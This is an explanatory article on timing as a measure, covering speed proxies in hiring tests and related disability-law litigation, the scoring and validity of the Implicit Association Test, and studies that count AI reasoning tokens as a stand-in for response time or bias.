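Employers often can't tell applicants exactly how a commercial test works, so what is known about a product needs to be kept separate from what its critics suspect. Kornilov writes that hiring platforms may analyse response times and vocal patterns, but does not name a product that scores response times. The article also corrects an earlier version's claim that the video-interview company HireVue dropped its analysis of facial expressions after research showed that it penalised autistic people. HireVue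 dropped the analysis in 2020, and there is no evidence that the analysis had that effect.

The ACLU's complaint against Aon concerns three products. Two of them have features related to timing, at least indirectly:

- **gridChallenge** is a working-memory test with nine items. Applicants see highlighted shapes for a very short time, do a distracting task, and then have to recall where the shapes were and in what order.
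- **vidAssess-AI** scores recorded interviews. It converts speech to text and then looks for words and phrases that it associates with personality traits.

The third, ADEPT-15, is a personality questionnaire. The ACLU alleges that it measures traits that overlap with signs of autism, depression and anxiety.

The timing feature in gridChallenge is how long the shapes are displayed, not how long the applicant takes to respond. Someone who needs longer to take in the shapes may do badly even with a good memory. The ACLU argues that the test probably disadvantages autistic people, citing studies in which they scored lower on other tests of working memory. Those studies did not use gridChallenge, but they are a reason to check it. According to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), it is unknown whether Aon or the employers who use the test have analysed its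 effect on disabled people.

Aon's own technical documentation provides better evidence about race. In one study, Black applicants scored 0.48 standard deviations below white applicants on gridChallenge, and Asian applicants scored 0.35 below. If an employer used this test alone, with a cutoff that passed 20% of white applicants, about 9% of Black applicants would pass, assuming normal distributions with equal spreads. These results do not show that the short display causes the gap.

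By the ACLU's account, a pause would affect a vidAssess-AI score only if it changed the transcript. The ACLU is concerned about the transcription itself. One of the product's developers wrote that it used a speech-recognition service from IBM, and a 2020 study found that an IBM system made about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white speakers. The ACLU acknowledges that Aon may use a different version from the one studied.

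In marketing material that the ACLU quotes, which predates the complaint, Aon said its tests had "no adverse impact" and argued that they reduce the influence of interviewers' first impressions. It also cited a case in which applicants who reported disabilities passed at a similar rate to those who did not. This evidence is relevant, but it has the weakness of any pooled comparison, and its disabled group includes only people who chose to report a disability. Aon's guide for applicants says that disabled people can ask the employer for "special arrangements". The ACLU objects that the guide also tells applicants there is "no possibility of bias", which may lead some to think they need no arrangements.

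In December 2025, Dustin Jones, an applicant with autism and other diagnoses, sued Aon and the outsourcing company MarketStar in a federal court in Illinois. The *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that MarketStar required ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge for all its US jobs and automatically rejected or deprioritised people with low scores, often before anyone read their applications. It also alleges that Aon never studied the tests' effects on people with autism, post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety, depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. The EEOC had dismissed Jones's earlier charge and issued a notice of the right to sue.

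*D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a case page from Public Justice, one of the legal organisations that brought the complaint against HireVue, describes a Deaf Indigenous woman who applied to be a seasonal manager at Intuit, a financial software company. She answered recorded questions on video, and the complaint alleges that HireVue's software does not accurately transcribe a deaf accent. According to the National Law Review, she also alleges that she asked for human captioning and did not get it, and that the automated feedback after her rejection advised her to "practice active listening". These allegations are about access and transcription, but they would also matter for timing if an employer measured how quickly she answered, since poor captions can delay an answer.

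### US disability law in late 2026

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) restricts tests that screen out disabled people. As the ACLU explains, an employer can defend such a test only by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, and that the applicant could not do the essential parts of the job even with a reasonable accommodation, such as different equipment or more time.

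The ADA also requires that test results for people with impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills reflect what the test claims to measure and not the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure those skills. A typing test can therefore penalise slow typing, but a reasoning test that does so is much harder to defend. The Act protects individuals as well as groups, so an applicant with a rare condition does not necessarily need statistics about other people who have it.

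In 2026 the federal government moved against disparate-impact law, a related part of discrimination law that concerns practices that appear neutral but disproportionately exclude a protected group. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that these guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment discrimination based on race, sex, religion and national origin. The EEOC had asked only about Title VII, so the opinion does not settle how the ADA applies to tests.

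NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the rules for federal hiring stopped referring to the guidelines on 31 July, with limited effect on private employers. The EEOC plans to rescind its own version. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final decision in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the agency had not yet issued a final rule.

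Employers can still be liable for disparate impact even if the guidelines disappear, so Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises them to keep checking for it. Former agency leaders dispute the Justice Department's opinion. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the Supreme Court has enforced the rules on disparate impact for decades without finding a constitutional conflict.

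Enforcement has changed more than the statutes have. Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action* explains that the EEOC's enforcement plan now gives priority to cases of intentional discrimination. Discrimination through a timing proxy is usually unintentional, so federal action against it under Title VII has become less likely. Private lawsuits such as Jones's, and complaints under state law, may become more important.

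### Finding and removing a timing proxy

The most direct check is to compare pass rates between groups, but this takes a lot of data. In the original example, with pass rates of 20% and 14%, an employer would need about 700 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. With 50 from each, we would expect 10 and 7 to pass, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Few employers will have 700 applicants with the same motor disability, and many applicants who have one will not disclose it.

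Kornilov recommends three methods that are meant to work without medical records. The first is counterfactual testing, in which a tester changes only one input. If adding 2 seconds to every answer lowers an applicant's score, the score depends on time. The test is inexpensive and requires no personal data, but it can't show whether an applicant's response time reflects a disability or a skill the job requires.

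The second method trains another model to guess disability from the first model's scores. Despite Kornilov's description, training and checking this model requires knowing the disability status of at least some people. The method can also give false reassurance. In the hiring example, the score breaks the four-fifths rule, but a tester who picks one person from each group and guesses that the one with the lower score belongs to the slower group will be right only 56% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

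The third method groups people by behaviour, such as irregular clicking or rapid typing, and compares their results. A difference between the groups is a reason to investigate. Kornilov writes that discrimination is present if some groups do systematically worse, but this goes too far, because people who click at random will do badly on any reasonable test.

Once an employer has found a timing proxy, the simplest remedy is to stop scoring speed. The cost depends on how well speed predicts performance in the job. Suppose that accuracy correlates at 0.40 with job performance, and that accuracy and speed are independent, as before. The correlation between the test score and job performance is then:

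| Correlation of speed with job performance | Accuracy + 0.5 × speed | Accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Removing speed from the score makes the test fairer and more accurate if speed is irrelevant to the job. If speed correlates at 0.2 with performance, removing it makes the test less accurate, and the employer has to weigh that loss against the effect on slower applicants. As a compromise, the employer could reduce the weight on speed from 0.5 to about 0.32, which would raise the ratio of pass rates to 0.80 at the 20% cutoff.

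If a job requires only a minimum speed, an employer can set that minimum and score only accuracy among those who meet it. If 98% of the first group meet the minimum, about 94% of the second group will. If the employer then selects the most accurate 20% of those who qualify, the second group's selection rate will be about 0.96 times the first group's. The employer won't learn who is faster than necessary, but that matters only if extra speed is useful.

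Another option is to measure the irrelevant delay and subtract it. An applicant who takes 1.5 seconds to choose an answer and 0.6 seconds to tap a marked spot would get a time of 0.9 seconds. This corrects for slow hands and some equipment problems, but it adds random error. If the average time for each task has a standard error of 0.05 seconds, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.07 seconds. Subtraction also assumes, as Donders did, that movement takes the same time in both tasks, and it doesn't correct for slow reading.

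Developers can also adjust a model until its scores no longer predict group membership. This removes differences between groups whether or not they matter for the job. Age predicts about 7% of the variation in the questionnaire times, and some of that variation probably reflects real differences in processing speed. Removing it could make the score less valid for a job that depends on processing speed. For most jobs, the employer would first need evidence that questionnaire times predict anything about the work.

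## Reaction times as a measure of bias in people and in AI models

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) infers a person's attitudes from how much longer they take to sort words and pictures under one rule than under another. The psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced it in 1998. *The Implicit Association Test* (Ratliff and Smith, 2024) reports that people have completed more than 40 million of these tests on the website of Project Implicit, a research collaboration. The test compares two averages from the same person, so delays from a slow phone or slow hands should affect both and largely cancel out. But like Donders's subtraction, the comparison assumes that the two tasks differ in only one respect.

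### How the test works

In the version about race, people sort faces and words by pressing one of two keys. The standard test has seven blocks, as Röhner and Lai (2021), in *A diffusion model approach for understanding the impact of 17 interventions*, describe:

| Block | Trials | One key | Other key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | White faces | Black faces |
| 2 | 20 | Good words | Bad words |
| 3 and 4 | 20 + 40 | White faces, good words | Black faces, bad words |
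| 5 | 40 | Black faces | White faces |
| 6 and 7 | 20 + 40 | Black faces, good words | White faces, bad words |

Researchers call the pairings in blocks 3 and 4 compatible, because they match the bias the test is meant to detect, and those in blocks 6 and 7 incompatible. Some participants do the incompatible blocks first, so that practice doesn't always favour the same pairing. Participants never have to say that a group is good or bad. The right answer for a Black face is always "Black", and the blocks differ only in which words share its key.

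The D-score summarises the difference:

D = (mean incompatible time − mean compatible time) / standard deviation of the person's times across both

Someone who averages 850 milliseconds on the incompatible blocks and 700 on the compatible ones, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 150/300 = 0.5. A person who takes twice as long throughout, averaging 1,700 and 1,400 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 600, also scores 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore keeps general slowness from inflating the score.

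The full procedure calculates one score from blocks 3 and 6 and another from blocks 4 and 7, then averages them. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) adds rules for excluding any response that took over 10 seconds and anyone who answered more than 10% of trials in under 300 milliseconds, since such people are usually pressing keys without trying to be right.

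The usual explanation of a positive score is that seeing a Black face brings "bad" to mind. That thought suggests the correct key in the compatible blocks but the wrong one in the incompatible blocks, where the decision is therefore harder and takes longer. If so, the extra time measures the strength of the association.

A score of zero is supposed to mean no preference, but critics have argued that the true neutral point is about half a standard deviation higher. If so, the test overstates the share of people with a preference for white people by about 30%. Greenwald and colleagues defend zero as the neutral point with an analysis of 36 studies, in which zero fitted the predictions of a theory about how associations relate to one another.

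Even a perfect measure of association might not measure prejudice. Dolan (2026) explains in *Direct self-reports outperform implicit bias tests in predicting race-related behavior* that sceptics think the test may pick up general cultural knowledge. A person can know a stereotype and be slowed down by it without believing it.

### Association or caution

In the diffusion model, an association that points to the wrong key lowers the drift rate, the speed at which evidence accumulates. A person could also slow down by demanding more evidence before answering. Suppose Carla finds the incompatible pairings harder, while David finds them just as easy but takes more care over them. With a non-decision time of 0.3 seconds, the formulas given earlier produce:

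| | Drift rate | Boundary separation | Accuracy | Mean response time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, compatible | 2 | 1.71 | 97% | 700 |
| Carla, incompatible | 1.2 | 1.71 | 89% | 850 |
| David, incompatible | 2 | 2.25 | 99% | 850 |

Carla and David both slow down by 150 milliseconds on the incompatible pairings. The model also predicts the spread of their times, which gives D-scores of 0.41 for Carla and 0.46 for David before any adjustment for errors. David appears slightly more biased, even though the pairings don't affect how easily he decides. Their accuracy distinguishes them, because Carla makes more mistakes on the incompatible pairings than on the compatible ones, while David makes fewer.

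Kyle LaFollette and colleagues looked for this effect in data from earlier studies. Their paper, *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test* (2026), covers 115,601 people and 39 topics, from age and race to economic policy. They fitted racing diffusion models, a type of race model, to estimate separately how easily people decided and how cautious they were.

They found that caution explained "significantly more variance" in D-scores than ease of decision did alone. An earlier abstract of *Challenging the Mechanism for the Implicit Association Test* adds that this held after also allowing for non-decision time. Neither abstract reports how much more, and in a sample of 115,601 people, an addition of less than 0.01% of the variance would be statistically significant. *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?*, an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where LaFollette works,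 calls caution "a central driver" of the scores, which suggests a much larger effect.

According to the same article, the researchers conclude that two people can get the same score for different reasons, and that extra caution on incompatible pairings makes some people look more biased than they are. They do not claim to have invalidated the test. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption behind the world's most widely used*, describes the caution as a conscious effort to avoid mistakes. The model can't establish that the caution is conscious, since it estimates how much evidence people wait for, not whether they chose to wait.

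Caution may partly reflect people's attitudes, rather than only contaminating the score. LaFollette and colleagues found that caution was the best predictor of the biases that people reported openly. People may notice the conflict between an association and the rule, and slow down because of it. Röhner and Lai point out that people generally want more evidence when a task is difficult. If the association causes the caution in this way, removing caution from the score would also remove some of the bias.

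Earlier work points the other way on self-reports. Röhner and Lai cite a 2007 study by Karl Christoph Klauer and colleagues in which ease of decision was related to openly reported attitudes and caution was not. In Röhner and Lai's own analysis, which used data from over 23,000 people, those who took the race test without any attempt to change their scores differed between the two kinds of pairing as follows:

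- ease of decision was lower on incompatible pairings by 0.84 to 1.07 standard deviations, depending on the study
- caution was higher by 0.28 to 0.58
- non-decision time was longer by 0.10 to 0.40

Ease therefore changed about twice as much as caution. This doesn't contradict LaFollette and colleagues, because they were explaining why people's scores differ. If incompatible pairings made the decision harder for everyone by the same amount, ease would account for most of the average score but none of the differences between people. Non-decision time, which people spend perceiving and pressing keys, was also longer, so it doesn't cancel out completely, but this is a smaller problem for the test.

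Caution also complicates research on reducing bias. Röhner and Lai examined 18 interventions, of which nine lowered D-scores immediately, but none of the nine had effects that lasted more than a couple of days. The more an intervention lowered D-scores, the more it tended to make incompatible pairings easier relative to compatible ones (a rank correlation of 0.90) and to shrink the difference in caution (0.85). One of the nine taught people to fake the test by slowing down when "Black" and "bad" shared a key and speeding up when "White" and "bad" did. A lower score after diversity training could therefore mean that people's associations have changed, that they have become equally careful on both pairings, or that they have learned how the test works.

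The problem may be worst for the most important topics. LaFollette and Rubez (2023) reported in a conference poster, *Dissociating Effects of Automatic from Controlled Processing on the Evaluation of Implicit*, that caution distorted the results more on socially sensitive tests. On a neutral test, such as sorting flowers and insects, people have no reason to worry about what a mistake would suggest about them.

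### Reliability and better scoring

Greenwald and colleagues, most of whom support the test as a research tool, report that scores are fairly consistent within a single session (internal consistency of 0.80) but correlate at only about 0.50 between two occasions. Some of what the test measures must therefore stay stable during a session but not last until the next one. A person's mood or caution that day could contribute.

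Suppose D-scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 across people. A reliability of 0.50 then implies a standard error of 0.4 × √0.5 = 0.28, so the score of 0.5 in the first example has a margin of error of about 0.55 either way and is compatible with no bias. Greenwald and colleagues accept that one test is not enough to diagnose an individual and compare one test to a single blood pressure reading. The average of eight tests reached a reliability of 0.89, as the standard formula for repeated measurements predicts: (8 × 0.5)/(1 + 7 × 0.5) = 0.89. But if David is cautious on every test, averaging would also measure his caution more reliably.

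In *Improving the reliability and validity of the IAT with a dynamic model*, Kvam, Irving and colleagues (2023) attribute almost all of the test's unreliability to its scoring. One of their reasons is that the D-score subtracts one noisy average from another. If the two averages each have a reliability of 0.90 and correlate at 0.80 across people, because slow people are slow in both, the subtraction removes most of the stable variation but none of the noise. The reliability of the difference is then (0.90 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.50.

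Kvam and colleagues' alternative uses accuracy and response times from the whole test to estimate how similar the categories are in a person's mind. The model represents "Black", "White", "good" and "bad" as directions in space, where a smaller angle means a closer association. Those angles determine how evidence accumulates in every block, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate each condition separately and subtract the results. The model has separate parameters for caution and non-decision time. Kvam and colleagues report that the model's parameters have a test-retest reliability of 0.80 to 0.90 and predict outcomes related to contact between groups better than D-scores do.

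Those figures are comparable to those of good questionnaires, and they suggest that the test data contain more information than the D-score extracts. They don't show what that information is about, since a person's general caution could be just as stable. In 2021, before this model appeared, Greenwald and colleagues wrote that no alternative scoring method had yet been established as an improvement.

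Other evidence comes from how well the tests predict behaviour. *On the predictive power of implicit measures of racial attitudes*, a researcher's blog post, discusses a 2025 study by Jordan Axt and colleagues, a collaboration between researchers who disagreed about the tests. Over 2,100 white Americans completed four indirect measures of racial attitudes, four direct ones and four behavioural tasks. The indirect measures predicted discriminatory behaviour, but explained only about 2.5% of the variation in it, equivalent to a correlation of 0.16. Dolan reports that direct questions predict it far better.

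A weak correlation may still be useful for comparing large groups, but it is a poor basis for decisions about individuals. Chicago Booth says some employers use the test in personnel evaluations and hiring discussions, even though Project Implicit says on its own website that the test "should not be used for diagnostic purposes".

### Counting reasoning tokens instead of milliseconds

Language models don't press keys, and their response times depend heavily on the hardware. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) therefore counted reasoning tokens, on the theory that a model generates more of them when a task requires more processing.

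Lee and Lai adapted ten tests from earlier research. In one, the model receives a list of male names, female names, career words and family words, followed by a rule. The rule is either compatible ("always categorize men as related to career and women as related to family") or the reverse. The model must then categorize a single name, such as Steve. Lee and Lai tested every combination of 323 words, 20 phrasings of the question and both rules, which took 12,920 calls for each of the three models they reached through an online service: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran the other two, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B, on their own computers.

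Each effect size below is the difference in the average number of tokens between the two rules, divided by the pooled standard deviation. A positive number means that the model used more tokens for the incompatible rule.

| Test | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen-3 8B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.04 | 0.72 | 1.02 | 1.45 | 0.24 |
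| Instruments/weapons, pleasant/unpleasant | 1.26 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 1.84 | 0.34 |
| Race, pleasant/unpleasant (1) | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| Race, pleasant/unpleasant (2) | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| Race, pleasant/unpleasant (3) | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.43 | −0.43 |
| Men/women, career/family | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.20 | −0.64 |
| Men/women, mathematics/arts | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.47 | −0.74 |
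| Men/women, science/arts | 1.05 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.56 |
| Mental/physical illness, temporary/permanent | 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.59 | −0.20 |
| Young/old, pleasant/unpleasant | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Four of the five models generally used more tokens for the incompatible rule. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more on average. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in seven of the ten tests, including all those about race and gender.

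Lee and Lai compare o3-mini's effect sizes with those from human studies, but the numbers aren't equivalent. A human effect size usually describes how consistent a difference is across people. In Lee and Lai's study, all the variation comes from giving one model different words and phrasings, so an effect size of 0.58 is more like one person's D-score.

The results for o3-mini are also less precise than they look, because every token count that OpenAI's service returned was a multiple of 64. On the career and family test, the model averaged 69.8 tokens for the compatible rule and 98.6 for the incompatible one, a difference of less than half of one 64-token increment. Rounding can exaggerate or hide a real difference, though it can't create one between two identical sets of answers. If every answer grew from 60 tokens to 70, the reported count would double from 64 to 128, but if every answer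 grew from 24 tokens to 63, it would stay at 64.

Some of the smaller effects are unstable. Lee and Lai collected two rounds of data from DeepSeek-R1, and on the young/old test the model used 9 extra tokens in one round and 25 in the other. They also report a significant effect for Qwen-3 8B on that test, but its difference of 23 tokens has a standard error of 27.

### What the extra tokens could mean

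A person taking the race test never calls a Black face unpleasant, but Lee and Lai's adaptation requires the model to give an answer that is offensive, or close to it, whichever rule it follows. The compatible rule requires the model to answer "unpleasant" for names common among African Americans, and the incompatible rule requires the same answer for names common among European Americans. This change to the task affects how the results can be interpreted.

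Reasoning about whether to comply could therefore add tokens that have little to do with association. On one race test, o3-mini used an average of 330 tokens even for the compatible rule, compared with 64 for flowers and insects. Sorting a name is unlikely to be five times as hard as sorting a flower. Lee and Lai excluded refusals from the main results, and when they included o3-mini's refusals, its effects on the race tests rose from about 0.65–0.72 to about 0.8. OpenAI does not release o3-mini's reasoning, so outsiders can't check what the model was working on.

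Lee and Lai suggest in their abstract that safety training probably explains Claude's reversal. Claude refused 21% of all requests, nearly always on the race tests, and 84% of its refusals came under the compatible rule. Its reasoning also contained far more discussion of bias than that of the other models whose reasoning Lee and Lai could read. In the body of the paper, however, they call the cause an open question, partly because "IAT" appeared in Claude's reasoning 1,231 times under the incompatible rule and only 441 times under the compatible one, although Claude used more tokens under the compatible one.

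Those counts are misleading because they don't account for refusals. Claude refused most of the compatible requests on the race tests, which left about 620 compatible answers to search, compared with about 2,520 incompatible ones. It mentioned the IAT in about 69% of the compatible answers and 47% of the incompatible ones. These rates fit the safety explanation better than Lee and Lai's totals do. But the safety explanation can't account for the gender results, where the reversal was largest and Claude hardly ever mentioned the IAT or refused.

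The tests on flowers and weapons, which involve no social group, suggest another explanation for the other models. Apart from one of o3-mini's gender tests, they show the largest effects in the table for all four models. When a model has to call a rose unpleasant, the rule conflicts with the ordinary meaning of the words. Some of the 20 phrasings make the conflict worse because they refer to the "correct" or "best" category without repeating the rule. The models may use the extra tokens to work out which instruction to follow.

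Lee and Lai could reply that this conflict is what they want to measure, because it would arise only if the model had learned to associate roses with pleasantness. But the size of the effect would then depend on both the strength of that association and how firmly the model follows instructions. A model with strong associations that applied the rule mechanically would show no effect. Researchers could separate the two influences by repeating the rule in every question, and by adding rules that contradict facts instead of attitudes, such as calling odd numbers even.

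Verbosity matters less, because a model that always writes long explanations does so under both rules, and the subtraction removes most of the effect, as it does for slow people. The subtraction doesn't correct for occasional long answers, though. Qwen-3 8B's answers under the incompatible rule on the young/old test averaged 270 tokens with a standard deviation of 444, so a few very long answers could have determined the result.

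The models also had no equivalent of the IAT's instruction to answer quickly, which is supposed to reveal people's associations before they can reconsider them. The models could reason at any length. Lee and Lai propose repeating the test with a low limit on tokens.

### Reasoning and biased answers

Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to more biased answers. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, scored what the models answered and ignored how many tokens they used. Their prompts gave a model a list of words, such as career and family terms, and asked it to pair each with one of two names, such as Ben or Julia. A score of 1 means that every pairing matched the stereotype, 0 means no bias, and −1 means that every pairing went against it. They tested 15 stereotypes 50 times each, with and without reasoning:

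| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning reduced the average bias by about 70% for the OpenAI and Anthropic models and made no significant difference to the other two. Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model, but for OpenAI they compared GPT-4.1 with o3, which may differ in more than reasoning.

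Apsel and Jones then tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not reduce the models' tendency to pair these words with positive or negative ones. If reasoning overrode learned text associations in general, it should have helped here too. The difference suggests that the models had learned to recognise and correct social stereotypes in particular, probably during safety training. They also cite studies in which reasoning increased bias on more direct measures, so the effect depends on the task as well as the model.

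These results make it hard to treat a token count as a measure of bias. A model may use extra tokens to identify and avoid a stereotype, in which case more reasoning would accompany less biased answers. Lee and Lai's test can't detect this, because the rule determines every answer. They also didn't examine whether models with larger token differences make more biased decisions, for example when comparing job applicants. The five models they tested all date from 2025, and replications on newer models are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the pattern would appear in models used at the end of 2026.

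## Reasoning length as a response time for AI models

Lee and Lai's bias test used reasoning tokens in place of milliseconds. Other researchers count them to test more broadly whether reasoning models use the most tokens on the problems that take people longest. If so, the length of a model's reasoning could serve as its response time, and might show how hard a question was or whether the answer needs checking.

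### Why researchers count tokens

Andrea de Varda, a researcher at MIT, gave people and reasoning models the same problems. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that de Varda timed the people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's processing time depends more on hardware than on effort.

A token count leaves out the model's processing of the question, whereas a person's response time includes reading it. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so 500 tokens from one model may contain more text than 500 from another. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, call the count "a coarse proxy" for computation and suggest that measuring how deeply the network processes each token might be better.

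Some reasoning tokens contribute little to the answer. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes research that used probes, tools that read a model's internal activity, and found that models sometimes keep writing out their reasoning after settling on an answer. Stopping early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports a study in which removing half of the reasoning barely affected performance.

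### The match with human times

*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, appeared in the journal PNAS in November 2025. It covers seven tasks: arithmetic in numerals, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning and ARC. In ARC, a visual puzzle, the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. An earlier version of the paper covered four kinds of reasoning. The main model was DeepSeek-R1.

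Within each task, the researchers checked whether the problems that took people longer also took the model more tokens. The correlation averaged 0.57 over the seven tasks. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) gives the range as 0.34 to 0.89. The researchers also compared the averages for whole tasks, which correlated at 0.97. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

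The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because it is based on only seven points and the tasks differ greatly. By the standard formula, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.81 to 0.996. A person solving an ARC puzzle has to colour in a grid square by square, and a model may write out several versions of the grid, so almost any system that works in steps would spend longer on ARC than on a sum. The within-task correlation is a harder test, and its value of 0.57 means that token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times between problems of the same kind.

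### Three objections and the replies

Three critical letters followed in PNAS in 2026, and de Varda and colleagues replied to each. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange.

Vankov and colleagues argued that the model may have learned how much text usually goes with each kind of problem, without adjusting its work to what a particular problem needs. When they changed the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b, its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about trivial problems such as 2 + 2. De Varda and colleagues replied that the reasoning traces are related to accuracy, and that token counts rise with the features that make arithmetic hard for people. On this view, the text about 2 + 2 is a minimum that the model writes for any problem, like the time Donders needed to repeat a vowel known in advance. This answers the objection about 2 + 2, but a correlation between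 token count and difficulty can't show that the extra tokens help the model find the answer.

Hu's letter suggested that the text may be scaffolding that helps the model produce the next piece of text without recording the computation that leads to the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that a trace's length can predict human times even if the trace isn't a faithful record, just as people's own accounts of how they solved a problem need not be accurate. De Varda had told MIT News that traces often contain errors and nonsense even when the answer is right, and that the real computation probably isn't in words. The reply is a sound defence of the correlation, but it doesn't establish when the correlation will hold. *Performative Thinking?*, which trained models from scratch to test whether length reflects difficulty, calls the correlation "brittle" in its subtitle.

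Dujmović objected that similar behaviour does not imply similar mechanisms, and compared people and models to a bird and a car. Both would presumably take longer over a longer journey, but for different mechanical reasons. De Varda and colleagues largely accept this. They claim only that people and models both spend more effort on problems that demand more, and that this is worth explaining. This narrower claim justifies using token counts as a sign of difficulty, but not fitting a diffusion model to them and interpreting the boundary separation as the AI model's caution.

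### What changing the effort setting shows

According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on computer chips for language models, OpenAI's effort settings run from none to max, and Google's Gemini has a similar control. Hu and Wang used such a setting to test whether the match with human times depends on how much a model writes. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high effort on all seven tasks except ARC.

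The match was almost the same at each effort level. The correlation across tasks was 0.89 at all three, and the average within-task correlation, on a transformed scale, was 0.570 at low effort, 0.567 at medium and 0.562 at high. Hu and Wang concluded that training determines how a model distributes its tokens among problems, and that the effort setting only caps the total.

But the effort setting barely changed the length of the reasoning. On arithmetic, both models used about as many tokens at high effort as at low, and on the other tasks the changes were small compared with the differences between tasks. Hu and Wang write in their methods that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting didn't change the length. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, ranged from 0.41 to 0.43, so the data were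 about 2.4 times as likely if effort made no difference as if it did. Researchers conventionally call evidence moderate only when this ratio is at least 3.

The same weakness affects Vankov and colleagues' experiment. If high effort adds few tokens, then unchanged accuracy can't show that tokens are useless.

A stronger setting might not have settled the question either. Hu and Wang correlated the logarithms of tokens and times. If high effort had tripled the length of every trace, it would have added the same amount to every token logarithm and left the correlation unchanged, whether the original match came from real sensitivity to difficulty or from learned habits of verbosity. The setting could separate these explanations only if it changed some traces proportionally more than others.

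Other models respond much more to the effort setting. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, a study of how the presentation of options affects agents' choices, estimates that GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and over 100 times as much at medium. Comparing token counts therefore requires knowing the setting. Even at a fixed setting, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cost about three times as much when the choice included a default option.

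Hu and Wang's more informative result comes from arithmetic, where they compared easier and harder versions of sums in four respects: addition or subtraction, carrying or not, two numbers or three, and one digit or two. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. The 48 are closer to 16 comparisons repeated three times, since the effort setting barely changed the arithmetic traces. Some of the differences also have a simple explanation, because a sum with three numbers is longer to write out than a sum with two.

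Carrying is a better test because sums of the same length can differ in whether they require it. For example, 27 + 45 requires carrying, but 23 + 45 does not. People took significantly longer on sums with carrying when the sums were written in numerals, but not when they were written in words. The larger model showed the same pattern, using significantly more tokens for carrying in numerals at all three settings. The smaller model did not show this pattern reliably. A habit of writing more about longer problems can't explain the larger model's result, but a habit of writing out the carrying step could.

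### Training method

Distillation makes a cheaper model by training it on the output of a stronger one. The student model learns to produce text like the teacher's written reasoning. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) tested whether students also inherit the match between the teacher's reasoning length and human response times. DeepSeek-R1, the teacher, had an average correlation of 0.64 with human times, while its students averaged 0.34. The difference is narrowly significant (p = 0.044).

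A student can therefore write long, plausible reasoning whose length is a poorer guide to difficulty than its teacher's. According to the paper's abstract, which covers 14 models, distillation even weakened the match between students' reasoning length and what people find hard. The abstract's explanation is that students lengthen their reasoning by a constant factor of about 2.44, however complex the problem. That can't be the full explanation, because multiplying every token count by the same number leaves a correlation unchanged. The students must also have lengthened some traces more than others, in ways unrelated to human difficulty.

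The result complicates Vankov and colleagues' objection, because if imitating long demonstrations were enough to produce the match, distillation should preserve it. The teacher learned partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and the distillation researchers conclude that this kind of training produces the match. Other evidence is less clear.

### Reading time and unfamiliar tasks

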